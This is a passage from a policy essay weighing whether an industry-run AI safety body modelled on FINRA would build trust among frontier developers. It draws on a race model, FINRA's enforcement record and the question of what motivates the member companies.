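A defender of the Authority could reply that it doesn't matter why companies create such a body if it makes them behave better. In the race example, a developer with enmity of 0.6 needs to be about 57 percent sure that its rival will keep to safe practice. It doesn't need to know whether the rival will do so out of friendliness or for fear of a penalty. If the developer thinks there is a 30 percent chance that its rival is friendly, a body that made hostile companies comply just 39 percent of the time would be enough:

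0.30 + 0.70 × 0.39 ≈ 0.57

The reply is right about bodies with real powers, but Kahn described serious weaknesses in FINRA, the model for the Authority. A former head of enforcement thought its fines were so low that some large brokerages would rather pay them than spend the money to comply. A consulting firm found that FINRA labeled no brokerages as high-risk in its first year with the power to do so, although at least 13 seemed to qualify. Fines of a few million dollars would deter a frontier developer hardly more than those under California's SB 53.

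A body created to please regulators could later build trust among its members. If every company has to follow the rules, a clean record doesn't show which ones are friendly, so members would learn more from what each company does when the rules leave it a choice. For example, a company might report a near miss that it could have kept quiet, or vote for a standard that would delay its own next model. Staff from different companies would also work together regularly, which could make such acts easier to interpret.

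The members' motives also affect how strict they decide to be. Companies that mainly want to please regulators have reason to choose visible rules that cost little to follow, and to cut the body's budget when regulators turn their attention elsewhere. Companies seeking a joint advantage have reason to choose rules that burden outsiders more than themselves. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, therefore wanted a clear plan for making the system mandatory and independent audits of whether companies met its standards. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* argued that self-regulation can be effective, but that safety and public trust will require the government and others to take part. FINRA has a federal supervisor that can object if its members let it weaken, but the three developers plan to start without one.
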